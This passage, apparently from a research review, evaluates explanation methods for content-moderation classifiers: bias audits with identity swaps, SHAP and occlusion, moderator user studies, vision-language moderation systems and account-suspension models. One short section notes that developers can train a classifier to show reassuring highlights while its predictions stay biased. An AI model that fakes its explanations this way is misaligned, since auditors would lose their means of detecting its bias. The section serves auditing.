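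A negative swap score means the marginalised term got the higher hate score. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, so the swap score is −0.06. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, which gives +0.12.

LGBTQIA+ terms fared worst, with negative averages for every service and both sets of sentences. The average for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", so an auditor who tests only one term per group could miss most of the bias. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Amazon's had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, but this bias disappeared on hateful sentences, as one would expect if other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

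For some groups, the swap results agreed with the SHAP results. Microsoft's service and Perspective tended to give lower scores to Asian and Latino terms than to "white", and SHAP listed "asian" and "latin" among the words that helped hateful HateXplain posts go undetected. This agreement is more convincing than either result alone because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Google's high false positive rates for Muslims led Hartmann and colleagues to expect a strong bias against Muslim terms, but the word swaps didn't show one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives, and they call for more research. But their own list of swaps includes "islam" and "christianity", so that word can't fully explain the false positives.

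A likelier explanation is that Google's service reacts to religion in general. It returns separate scores for 16 categories, including "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". For each service, Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best matched a dataset and used the highest score among them. If they included the religion category, a harmless sentence about Muslims could get a high score for being about religion, and the score would stay high if "Muslim" were replaced with "Christian".

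This explanation would also fit Google's especially poor results for Jewish and disabled people, since sentences about disability could score high for "Health". It would fit the word lists too, where Google's top entries for false positives include "mormon" and "hindu" on ToxiGen, and "christians" and "tax" on HateXplain. None of this is proof, but rescoring the posts with only the categories for insults and hate would show whether the explanation is right.

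A swap compares one group with another, so it can't detect a service that penalises every religion equally. As the example shows, SHAP can detect this kind of bias because it compares the word with a mask. The HateXplain swaps were also a poor test for Muslim terms, because 97% of the 4,140 posts containing them were hateful and only about 120 were harmless.

### Finding the biased predictions

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues tested much more directly whether highlights could predict the bias that identity swaps revealed. They ran 16 variants of explanation methods on two collections of online comments, using classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa and three language models prompted to judge toxicity.

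They define the individual unfairness of a prediction as

IU(*x*) = | *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*′) |

where *f* is the probability of the label that the model chose for comment *x*, and each *x*′ is the same comment with the identity terms of another group. Suppose a comment about Muslims gets 0.80 for "toxic", the Christian version gets 0.50 and the Jewish version 0.66. The average of the two swapped versions is 0.58, so the individual unfairness is 0.22.

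Averaging can hide bias when there are more than two groups. If the original scored 0.60 and the other two versions scored 0.40 and 0.80, the individual unfairness would be zero, even though the scores differ widely. An auditor should also look at each difference separately.

A comment's reliance on identity terms is the attribution score of its identity term, or the score furthest from zero if it has several such terms. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of their results for race, along with the comprehensiveness of each method's highlights on BERT, in percentage points.

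| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

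Occlusion did best on BERT, but the L2 norm of the gradient did best on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Wang and colleagues call both methods effective for finding biased predictions. This is fair for BERT, where a correlation of 0.66 would help an auditor decide which comments to examine first. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation is 0.32, so an auditor could infer little from it about any single comment.

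The two studies used SHAP under very different conditions, so Kernel SHAP's poor result does not necessarily undermine the audit of the commercial services. Wang and colleagues report that Kernel SHAP took 0.138 seconds per comment on BERT, while occlusion took 0.330 seconds. Occlusion needs only about one run of the model per token, so Kernel SHAP probably used very few samples. Its poor result does suggest that heavily approximated SHAP scores are a bad way to find bias.

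Faithfulness, as measured by deletion tests, did not determine which methods succeeded. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling correlation with unfairness. Taking absolute values of the occlusion scores removed almost all of their comprehensiveness but slightly improved the correlation. Absolute values put words that lower the classifier's score near the top of the ranking, so deleting the top words no longer weakens the prediction much. The correlation depends only on the identity terms, for which the size of the effect may be enough without its direction.

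An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a method for finding bias by its comprehensiveness alone. Deletion tests evaluate the whole ranking of words, but a bias audit depends on one particular score being right. The tests also measure the effect of removing a word, which can differ from the effect of replacing it with another group's name.

Gradients and occlusion may succeed partly because high reliance identifies comments that the model was unsure about, since scores near 0.5 move most easily under both masking and swapping. Comparing the methods with a ranking of comments by how close their scores are to 0.5 would show how much the highlights add.

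Occlusion also saves very few queries. With three religions, measuring individual unfairness directly takes three queries per comment, and occlusion takes at least two. Gradients take little enough compute to be worthwhile for a developer with access to the weights. Otherwise, highlights are most useful for terms that nobody thought to swap. Wang and colleagues found that for gender bias, measuring reliance only on pronouns like "he" and "her" worked almost as well as using a list of 222 words per gender. This should reassure auditors with incomplete lists, although a dialect or a coded nickname may be much harder to find this way.

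### Comparing models and groups

A developer might also want to use highlights to choose the least biased of several models. Wang and colleagues tried this with ordinary models and versions trained or prompted to be less biased. They ranked the models by their average reliance on identity terms in one set of comments, then compared that ranking with the models' average individual unfairness on another set.

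No explanation method reliably picked the fairest model. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the first set was a better predictor and often took less computation. For the language models, it ranked every candidate correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that training against bias changes the attribution scores themselves, so that a score of 0.2 in one model doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in another. A developer who wants to compare models should therefore use the swaps to measure unfairness directly.

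Passing a swap test doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. One version of BERT was trained with extra copies of the comments in which the identity terms were swapped. On race, this made the model less sensitive to the group's name, and its average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But its errors became less evenly distributed. The gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.04 to 18.45. An audit should therefore report both individual unfairness and error-rate gaps. Error-rate gaps are hard to estimate from small samples, though. Neither highlights nor the gaps measured on 200 to 500 comments predicted the models' ranking on the test set better than chance.

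Highlights can also distort a comparison between groups within a single model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied simple models that imitate a more complex one, as LIME's linear formula does. They proved that

gap in the imitation − gap in the original = mean error for group 1 − mean error for group 2

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of posts about Muslims and 20% of posts about Christians, a gap of 10 points. If a model built to imitate it flags 24% and 20%, the imitation's errors are −6 and 0 points, and its gap is only 4 points. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the quality of the imitation was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than on average. They used tables of data on subjects such as income and medical care, so the problem could be quite different in size for posts.

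### Language models and people as judges

An auditor could skip attribution scores and ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments mentioning race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether bias had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it for the five or ten words that mattered most and counted the prediction as biased if these included an identity term.

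For comparison, they flagged the half of predictions with the highest gradient scores on identity terms. If a method works, the predictions it flags should have higher individual unfairness than the rest.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
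| GPT-OSS-120B, direct answer | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's direct answers were misleading, because the predictions it called biased were among the fairest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 10% of predictions it flagged accounted for only about 17% of the total unfairness, while the half flagged by the gradient accounted for about 98%.

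The gradient clearly outperformed these two judges. The result is weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable. But any judge that sees only a comment and its label has to guess how the classifier would react to a different group. A capable model would help an auditor more by writing versions of the comment that name other groups and running them through the classifier.

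Wang and colleagues also ran a small user study with 48 comments related to race. Participants first judged whether each comment was toxic. They then saw either three highlights with signed scores or three without signs, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes.

| Highlight | Correlation with unfairness | How easy to interpret (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.43 | 2.9 |
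| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The highlights that people found easiest to interpret were among the least helpful for spotting bias. A moderation team that chooses its display based on auditors' preferences could therefore choose a poor one. Four of the six participants said that highlights without signs helped them more because they were less noisy.

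With only 48 comments, the differences between the best methods could easily be due to chance. The study also includes no bias ratings made without highlights. Some comments may look likely to trigger a biased prediction regardless of the highlights, so the correlations don't establish that the highlights helped.

### Highlights as a training target

Developers can train a model to produce reassuring highlights while still making biased predictions. An outside auditor should therefore not accept a developer's highlights as proof that a classifier ignores identity terms.

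Wang and colleagues tried to reduce bias by penalising high attribution scores on identity terms during training. This often worked, and it consistently narrowed the gaps in false negative rates with little loss of accuracy. But even when developers have honest intentions, training a model to have low scores on these words could make the scores less informative about the bias that remains.

Researchers repeated their search for biased predictions on BERT models they had trained with a penalty based on explanation scores to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods still detected bias well. Attention did much worse, especially when the penalty also used attention scores. Integrated Gradients also became less able to find bias when the penalty used gradients.

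An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method, if any, the developer used in training, and then choose a different one. The result is encouraging for occlusion, but these models were trained to be fairer, and occlusion might be less reliable when a developer is trying to hide something. Results from identity swaps are harder to dismiss, because they measure the scores that users' posts would get.

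### What it takes to repeat an audit

Auditors can do most of this work with query access alone, but gradient and attention methods require access to the model's inner workings. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give researchers at least partial access of this kind, and note that EU rules on data access for researchers did not extend to Jigsaw. The cost of queries also keeps many researchers and civil-society groups from running large audits. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) develops methods for auditing language models with fewer queries.

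The choice of test posts matters as much as the auditor's access to the classifier. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit can over- or underestimate a disparity if its queries don't represent the people the model serves. It proposes pooling statistics from organisations that each hold a small set of relevant texts. Half the texts in the 2025 audit's datasets were hateful, unlike in a normal comment section. Those datasets are suitable for comparing services, but a newspaper would need a sample of its own comments to estimate how many it wrongly removes.

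Someone repeating the audit would also need to use the same model. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw disclosed a version number only for the interface through which users send posts, and a provider can replace the model without changing that number. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about OpenAI's current moderation service, whose model may change while its name, which ends in "latest", stays the same.

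An auditor can catch some unannounced changes to the service by sending it the same 200 posts every day, which takes under four minutes at one query a second. If the scores for those posts shift, the auditor should not average highlights from before the shift with highlights from after it. This check matters for slow methods because the service can change during the experiment, and the SHAP experiment in the 2025 audit ran for more than five weeks.

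The same researchers advise anyone archiving Perspective's scores to record the query date, the threshold and the interface version. An audit with highlights needs more than that:

- every altered copy of each post, with its score in every category
- the explanation method, software version, tokenizer, filler, number of samples and random seed
- the full list of identity terms and their replacements
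- the coders' labels from before and after they saw the highlights

The scores by category would probably have been enough to resolve the puzzle about Google and Muslim terms. The auditor should also record any limit on how much of a post the classifier scores. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Masking a word after that point would leave the score unchanged, so the word would look harmless even though the model had never processed it.

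These records will soon be the only way to check part of the 2025 audit. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective after February 2026 and will shut it down at the end of the year, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* schedules the retirement of the Azure service for early 2027. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study its error rates. But making a new highlight requires Perspective's scores for altered versions of those texts, which will be impossible to get after the shutdown.

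## What human moderators do with highlights and written reasons

An explanation can affect how fast and how accurately a moderator works, how upsetting the work is, and how readily the moderator accepts wrong flags. An experiment that measures one of these effects is weak evidence about the others. Most experiments so far have used crowdworkers or students instead of working moderators.

### Speed

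The best evidence on speed comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule it supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked words and gave their role. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

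The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. The policy text made no difference to speed, perhaps because these moderators already knew the policy. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8% for the policy text.

Nine moderators clearly sped up with the tags, 13 showed no clear change and three slowed down. The three who slowed down had the tags in their first batch, when they were still getting used to the posts, so the tags may not have been the cause.

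These figures probably overstate what a LIME or SHAP highlight would achieve, because people wrote the tags. Calabrese and colleagues used human-made tags because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%. A SHAP highlight doesn't label words as a target or a comparison, and it may mark irrelevant words. The experiment also didn't test marked words without these role labels, so it is unclear whether the marking or the labels saved the time.

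### Highlights and edited posts

Nguyen and colleagues compared LIME highlights with counterfactual explanations, which are slightly edited versions of posts that the classifier would not flag. In one example, the edit replaced "chinese virus" with "corona virus". The researchers wrote the edits by hand because automatic tools produced nonsense or rewrote the tweets too heavily. They ran the edited tweets through the classifier to confirm that it no longer flagged them.

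The 283 participants were crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. They all judged the same 12 tweets, which a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Six of the flags were wrong. Each participant saw highlights, counterfactuals or no explanation. The table shows the main differences. Discomfort is the total rise in six negative feelings, each rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 24. Stereotyping is the average rise in agreement with three biased statements, also on a five-point scale. The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations.

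| Measure | Comparison | Averages | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Highlights and no explanation | 1.70 and 3.42 | 0.31 |
| Stereotyping | Counterfactuals and no explanation | 0.19 and 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Discomfort with counterfactuals | Asian and non-Asian participants | 4.11 and 1.74 | 0.43 |
| Time for 12 tweets with counterfactuals | Asian and non-Asian participants | 257 and 349 seconds | 0.54 |

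Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights reduced discomfort because people could look at a few marked words without reading the whole tweet. If so, highlights can also lead to mistakes, because a moderator who reads only the marked words will miss that a slur was quoted or reclaimed.

One counterfactual edit removed only a hashtag from a tweet insulting Chinese people, and the classifier then accepted the tweet with the insult still in it. Participants may have concluded that the insult was acceptable, which could explain the rise in stereotyping. Counterfactuals are easier to verify than highlights, since anyone can rescore the edited post, but they had a worse effect on the people who read them.

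The last two rows show that Asian participants worked faster with counterfactuals but found the task more upsetting. A platform that cared only about speed would therefore have an incentive to give anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators. Nguyen and colleagues warn against this and suggest that regulation may be needed.

All of these results are tentative. The study compared three pairs of conditions on five measures, which makes 15 comparisons, and comparing Asian with non-Asian participants in each condition adds another 15. Chance alone would make one or two of the 30 significant, and none of the reported results would survive a strict correction for that many tests. People were also slower with either kind of explanation than with none. This doesn't contradict the Snapchat result, because crowdworkers who see a new display for only 12 tweets have little time to learn to use it.

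### Accuracy and wrong flags

Nguyen and colleagues report that highlights led to more accurate decisions than counterfactuals, with average accuracy of 0.476 and 0.465. They give an effect size of 0.34, but the averages and their spread imply about 0.10, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Either way, the difference is less than half a tweet out of 12. They report no significant gain over having no explanation.

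Accuracy was also low. Six of the 12 tweets were hateful, so answering "hateful" every time would have scored 0.5. The tweets were the ones the classifier had flagged with the least confidence, and participants may have disagreed with the two students who labeled them. The average also combines correct and wrong flags, so it can't show whether highlights made people more likely to accept the wrong ones.

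Calabrese and colleagues tested whether wrong explanations mislead moderators. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless but presented as violations, and another 10% broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on these posts. Each moderator saw 80 posts of each of these two types in each setting, so this is fairly good evidence that experienced moderators can resist wrong explanations.

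This may not hold for less accurate classifiers. In Dhara and Sheth's test on Civil Comments, 38% of the flagged comments were harmless. Moderators who often see wrong explanations may start to ignore the useful ones too. Newcomers may also be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment which found that wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hate speech.

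Studies of other tasks suggest that people's accuracy depends on what the display shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI model, on questions where the model was not very confident. Seeing the model's evidence but not its verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. This was the only form of help tested that improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong.

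*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but not significantly on questions it got wrong. The paper interprets the difference as overreliance. However, the questions the model got wrong were harder, and people answered only 19.3% of them correctly without help and 24.6% with it, so the evidence for harm is weak.

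A platform could try something similar by showing moderators the highlighted passage without the score. However, posts in a review queue have usually been flagged already, so moderators can guess the verdict. Mixing in some unflagged posts would make that guess less reliable. Highlights also differ from the evidence in the fact-checking study because a moderator can't easily tell whether a highlight is faithful. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which studies AI help for users who report illegal content, notes that explanations can increase overreliance when they are hard to verify.

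### Trust and agreement

After the Snapchat experiment, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags to the other settings. Some also complained about the deliberate errors, which suggests they were reading the tags critically. But the small study of bias auditing suggested that preference is a poor guide to quality.

*Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily researchers can mistake agreement for better judgement. Its 40 volunteers, 34 of them students, rated English or German posts after seeing a suggested label. Depending on the group, the label came from a person, a classifier, or a classifier with a person's corrections. The last group saw the classifier's label in a dashboard with SHAP highlights, a chart of influential words, a confidence gauge and similar posts.

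In German, the dashboard group agreed with the suggested label 76% of the time, more than any other group. In English, the group with human-corrected labels agreed most, also at 76%. Geleta and colleagues conclude from the German result that the dashboard improves moderators' decisions.

That doesn't follow, because they measured agreement with the classifier's label, not accuracy. The German classifier was right only 68% of the time. If the posts shown were typical, people who agreed with it 76% of the time must have accepted wrong labels on at least 8% of posts. The dashboard may have helped people recognise correct labels, or it may have made them trust the classifier too much. Each group had at most ten people per language, so the differences could also be chance. And since the dashboard combined several aids, none of the effect can be attributed to the highlights alone.

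A better experiment would include people who see no label and people who see only a label, and would score everyone's accuracy. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses these conditions in a preregistered experiment on toxic conversations. It adds two kinds of hint with an explanation, one of which pairs a short excerpt with a sentence about a pattern such as "promotes violence".

### Models that write their reasons

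A language model can moderate a post and write its reasons, and a vision-language model can do the same for a picture. A written reason can name the rule, the group under attack and the context, none of which a highlight can show. But it can also describe something that isn't in the picture, whereas a highlight can only mark the wrong part of it.

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, asked ordinary vision-language models whether photographs of protests were violent. The photographs had violence scores below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost none showed any violence. The models still labelled many of them violent, with the explanation that protests are easily associated with conflict. Bao and colleagues call these "unfounded associations".

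Their own system, VModA, uses the same models in stages. It first enlarges details of the picture and checks them against a written rule. If it finds no violation, it has the model describe the objects, what they are doing, and then any hidden meaning, and checks each description against the rule. The table shows the share of nearly nonviolent protest photographs that each model classified as violent.

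| Model | Asked directly, score below 0.1 | In VModA, score exactly 0 | In VModA, score up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 82% | 20% | 20% |
| MiniCPM-V | 58% | 13% | 7% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 30% | 0% |

This is a large improvement. Some of the remaining flags may be justified, because a few of the photographs with a score of 0 contain aggressive slogans, which the scores don't measure. But the comparison doesn't show that better reasoning caused the improvement. VModA's rule prohibits violence meant to shock or disgust viewers, and this wording may have narrowed what the models counted as violent.

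VModA flags a picture if any of its stages finds a violation, which makes false positives more likely. Two of its test sets, on blood and school bullying, contain only violations, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On 817 memes from a humour site, two versions of VModA agreed on 337 flags, and human annotators confirmed 259 of them. The other 78, or 23%, were apparently wrong. Searching for hidden meaning helps VModA catch many hateful memes, but it also makes more likely the kind of speculation that led it to wrongly flag protests.

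Vision-language models sometimes refuse to judge sexual or violent material, so VModA submits the same question ten times. A separate language model, which never processes the picture, then discards the refusals and merges the other answers into one reason. That reason can therefore combine arguments from several answers, including conflicting ones.

Bao and colleagues also found labelling errors in the meme datasets. They selected memes where at least three of four models disagreed with the original label, and human annotators judged the label wrong for 356 of 489 memes in one dataset and 525 of 683 in the other. This method could help clean up training data, but it relied on the models' verdicts, so it doesn't show that the models' written reasons were sound.

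*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a single vision-language model, also called SafeVision, trained to moderate pictures. The model can return a label alone or with an explanation, and users can add new categories by describing them in the prompt. It takes 0.065 seconds per picture for a label alone and 0.313 seconds with an explanation. On the larger of the two datasets that Xu and colleagues built, it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o.

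Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the explanations from 0 to 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the picture. SafeVision's explanations averaged 8.99, and GPT-4o's own averaged 8.04. These ratings may show that the explanations are well written and describe the picture correctly, but they don't measure faithfulness, because an explanation could accurately describe a knife that had no influence on the label.

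SafeVision's training gives little reason to assume that its explanations are faithful. One stage penalizes errors in the label more than errors in the explanation, which makes sense for accuracy but doesn't tie the explanation to the label. SafeVision's average accuracy across six test sets was 0.891 both with and without explanations, so it evidently doesn't need to write an explanation to reach that accuracy. The explanation may therefore be a justification rather than a record of how it chose the label.

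### Checking a written reason

Some written reasons can be tested by holding the model to them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this a self-consistency check. For moderation, it could work like this:

1. Have the model judge a post.
2. Ask it to edit the post as little as possible so that it would permit it.
3. Submit the edited post in a new session, so that the earlier request can't influence the answer.
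4. If the model still flags the edited post, the explanation was unfaithful.

A tester can check a model's own list of important words with a deletion test that allows "unknown" as an answer. The test needs only query access. A model could pass it without explaining much by hiding the whole post, but Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews and three reading tasks, none of which involved moderation. No type of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful type for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and redacted texts for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were reliable only on film reviews, and its lists of words only on two of the other tasks. The paper concludes that people should not generally trust a model's explanations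 of itself.

These models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current moderation systems. A more capable model might describe its own decisions better, or it might only write more convincing reasons. The evaluations of SafeVision and VModA don't show which, because they measure accuracy and text quality. To find out, a platform would have to run the check on its own model and posts.

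Free-form reasons are harder to check, because a statement such as "this post spreads hatred" doesn't predict how the model would classify an edited version of the post. More specific reasons can be tested. If a model labels a photograph of a protest violent and the stated reason is that crowds suggest conflict, an auditor can submit a photograph of an equally dense crowd at a concert. If the model labels the concert peaceful, the crowd alone can't explain why it flagged the protest.

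### Asking ten questions instead of one

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, split the decision into parts by having a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a post. The first eight cover whether the post targets a protected group, is hostile, contains a slur, dehumanises people, blames a group for society's problems, supports discrimination, threatens or wishes harm, or encourages violence. The last two cover whether the writer endorses the message and whether members of the group would feel harmed.

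The model answers each question separately, without access to its other answers, and is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, then combines the answers, so anyone can follow the path that led to a flag.

Girón and colleagues argue that word highlights cannot show how factors like endorsement and dehumanisation combine to produce a decision. If a classifier flags both "Immigrants are parasites" and "My uncle says immigrants are parasites, and he's wrong", a highlight would probably mark "parasites" in each. If the model instead answered a checklist of questions and a decision tree used the answers, a moderator could see whether the model wrongly answered that the second writer endorses the insult, or answered correctly and the tree flagged the post anyway. These faults need different repairs, but a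 moderator couldn't tell from a highlight which one had occurred.

The argument is correct about what a highlight leaves out, but the omission isn't always a flaw in the highlight. An ordinary classifier may have no internal representation of endorsement, and in that case a neat list of concepts would be misleading.

The checklist also makes only the final step transparent. The tree shows that a "yes" on dehumanisation contributed to a flag, but not why the language model answered "yes". The model writes a short justification for each answer, but Girón and colleagues did not test whether these justifications are faithful. When the model refuses to answer or ignores the required format, the system picks whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gives the higher probability. The text beside that answer may then be a refusal and give no reason for the answer.

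In one example from Girón and colleagues, a post in what looks like African American English uses a form of a racial slur that is common in the dialect. The people who labelled the post had not considered it hate speech, but the checklist flagged it, with the justification that the word is a slur, the writer endorses the insult and the description is dehumanising. Girón and colleagues call the original label a clear mistake. It may be, but a checklist biased against the dialect could produce the same result. The written reasons make the flag sound like a careful application of the rules, so a moderator who doesn't know the dialect might be less likely to question it.

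A decision can be uncertain even when the path to it is clear. For a song lyric with slurs and a reference to killing, the answers were that the lyric contained a slur, that the writer didn't endorse the message, and that the lyric expressed a wish for harm. The tree classified it as harmless with a confidence of 0.51, which means the training posts on the same branch were split almost evenly. A display showing only the answers would hide this uncertainty, so moderators should see the confidence too.

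The checklist was clearly more accurate than asking the same language model directly whether a post is hate speech. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on HateXplain, it raised the chance of scoring a random hateful post above a random harmless one from 0.63 to 0.80. The comparison favours the checklist, though, because its prompts include worked examples and its tree learns from labelled posts, while the direct question was asked without examples or training on labelled posts.

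The checklist had mixed results against models trained directly on labelled posts. When both methods learned from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the trained Mistral model scored 0.91 on the other datasets and the checklist scored 0.90. When both learned from HateXplain, the trained model scored 0.66 on the others and the checklist scored 0.90.

Girón and colleagues also call the checklist more robust because it keeps a larger share of its original score on new datasets. But a low original score makes that share larger. DeBERTa was the most robust model trained on HateXplain by this measure, at 194%, because it scored only 0.15 on HateXplain itself, far worse than guessing.

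Nobody has yet tested whether the checklist helps moderators. Like the tags that saved time at Snapchat, it names targets and dehumanising comparisons, but it doesn't point to the words. Occlusion, which hides one word at a time, could identify them by showing which words change the answer on dehumanisation or endorsement. For a post of 20 words, asking all ten questions about the original and each version with a word hidden takes 210 queries, or about 26 seconds at the speed that Girón and colleagues report for the Mistral model on one graphics card.

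## Explaining and justifying action against an account

When a platform suspends an account for particular posts, an explanation has to connect several scores to one penalty. A platform can also suspend an account for its behaviour, and then there may be no words or pictures to highlight.

### Strikes and account classifiers

For most violations on Facebook, Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets a penalty for each strike. The first brings a warning, and the next five restrict features such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting anything for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven days, and any further strike for 30 days. A user who keeps breaking the rules after that loses the account. Users can see their violations on the Account Status page, and Meta removes a strike if it finds the post was permitted.

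According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removal adds a strike depends on how severe the content is, when the user posted it and in what context. A highlight on the post can't show how Meta weighed any of these factors.

Under Meta's *Disabling accounts* policy, one severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can lead to a ban without a series of strikes. Meta may also ban or restrict people for liking or saving such content, or for belonging to groups that it removed for severe violations. Someone banned for group membership may not have written anything that a highlight could mark.

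Other systems score the whole account. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Facebook built to find fake and hijacked accounts. It computes more than 20,000 features per account, many of them from the account's friends and their connections. A scammer who controls how many friend requests an account sends can't control how many its friends send. The researchers estimate that the system cut the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by about 27%, beyond what other defences had achieved.

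That design makes it hard to explain a flag to the person affected. A neural network condenses the features into a short list of numbers, and decision trees then compute the score from them. SHAP applied to the trees would attribute the score to those numbers, which have no names. Tracing the score back to the original features could produce a reason such as "your friends send many friend requests", which the user can neither check nor change. Another Facebook system, *TIES* (2020), learns from the sequence of an account's interactions over time, and its developers left interpretability for later work.

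### SHAP on bots and suspended accounts

Smaller models are much easier to interpret. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019) applies SHAP to a bot classifier with only 20 features. Long screen names and following many accounts pushed the score towards "bot". A verified badge, many followers and many likes given pushed it towards "human". *Research on social bot identification through behavioral feature analysis* also finds that ordinary users like far more posts than bots do.

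The 2019 paper warns that such a summary is too simple, because features interact. Giving few likes usually makes an account look more like a bot, but this matters less if the account is gaining followers quickly. A user told only that "you rarely like posts" might start liking posts and find that their score barely changes.

The most influential feature can also differ between studies. In *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021), which examined accounts active around the 2020 US election, it was how many lists other users had added the account to.

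Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *I'll be back*, used SHAP to study account suspensions. They started with 56,927 accounts that had tweeted about India's 2019 election and that Twitter had suspended by the end of June that year. When they checked again in October, 1,626 of these were active. Some had probably served a temporary suspension, and Twitter may have suspended others by mistake. The researchers trained classifiers to tell suspended, restored and normal accounts apart, two groups at a time, with F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.84.

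Account age and the share of retweets had the most influence. The raw data fit this: 47.6% of the suspended accounts were created in March or April 2019, compared with 11.5% of the restored accounts and 7.9% of the normal ones. About 70% of the suspended accounts had only retweeted, compared with 48% of the normal ones. Measures of the tweets' emotional content had little influence, which Kapoor and colleagues take as a sign that Twitter suspends and restores accounts for their properties rather than for what they tweet.

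This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The SHAP scores explain the researchers' own classifiers, and Twitter may have used different information to reach the same decisions. The content features also covered only emotions, such as anger and joy, and how positive or negative the tweets were. None recorded whether a tweet contained a threat or a slur. Still, the conclusion may be right for many of these accounts, since Twitter's policy at the time described most suspended accounts as spammy or fake.

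One of their results shows how a single SHAP score could mislead a user. In the comparison of restored and normal accounts, longer tweets counted towards "restored" when measured in characters but towards "normal" when measured in words. The two measures normally rise together, so the opposite signs probably reflect how the classifier combined two overlapping features. A platform should not give a user either score as a reason for acting against their account.

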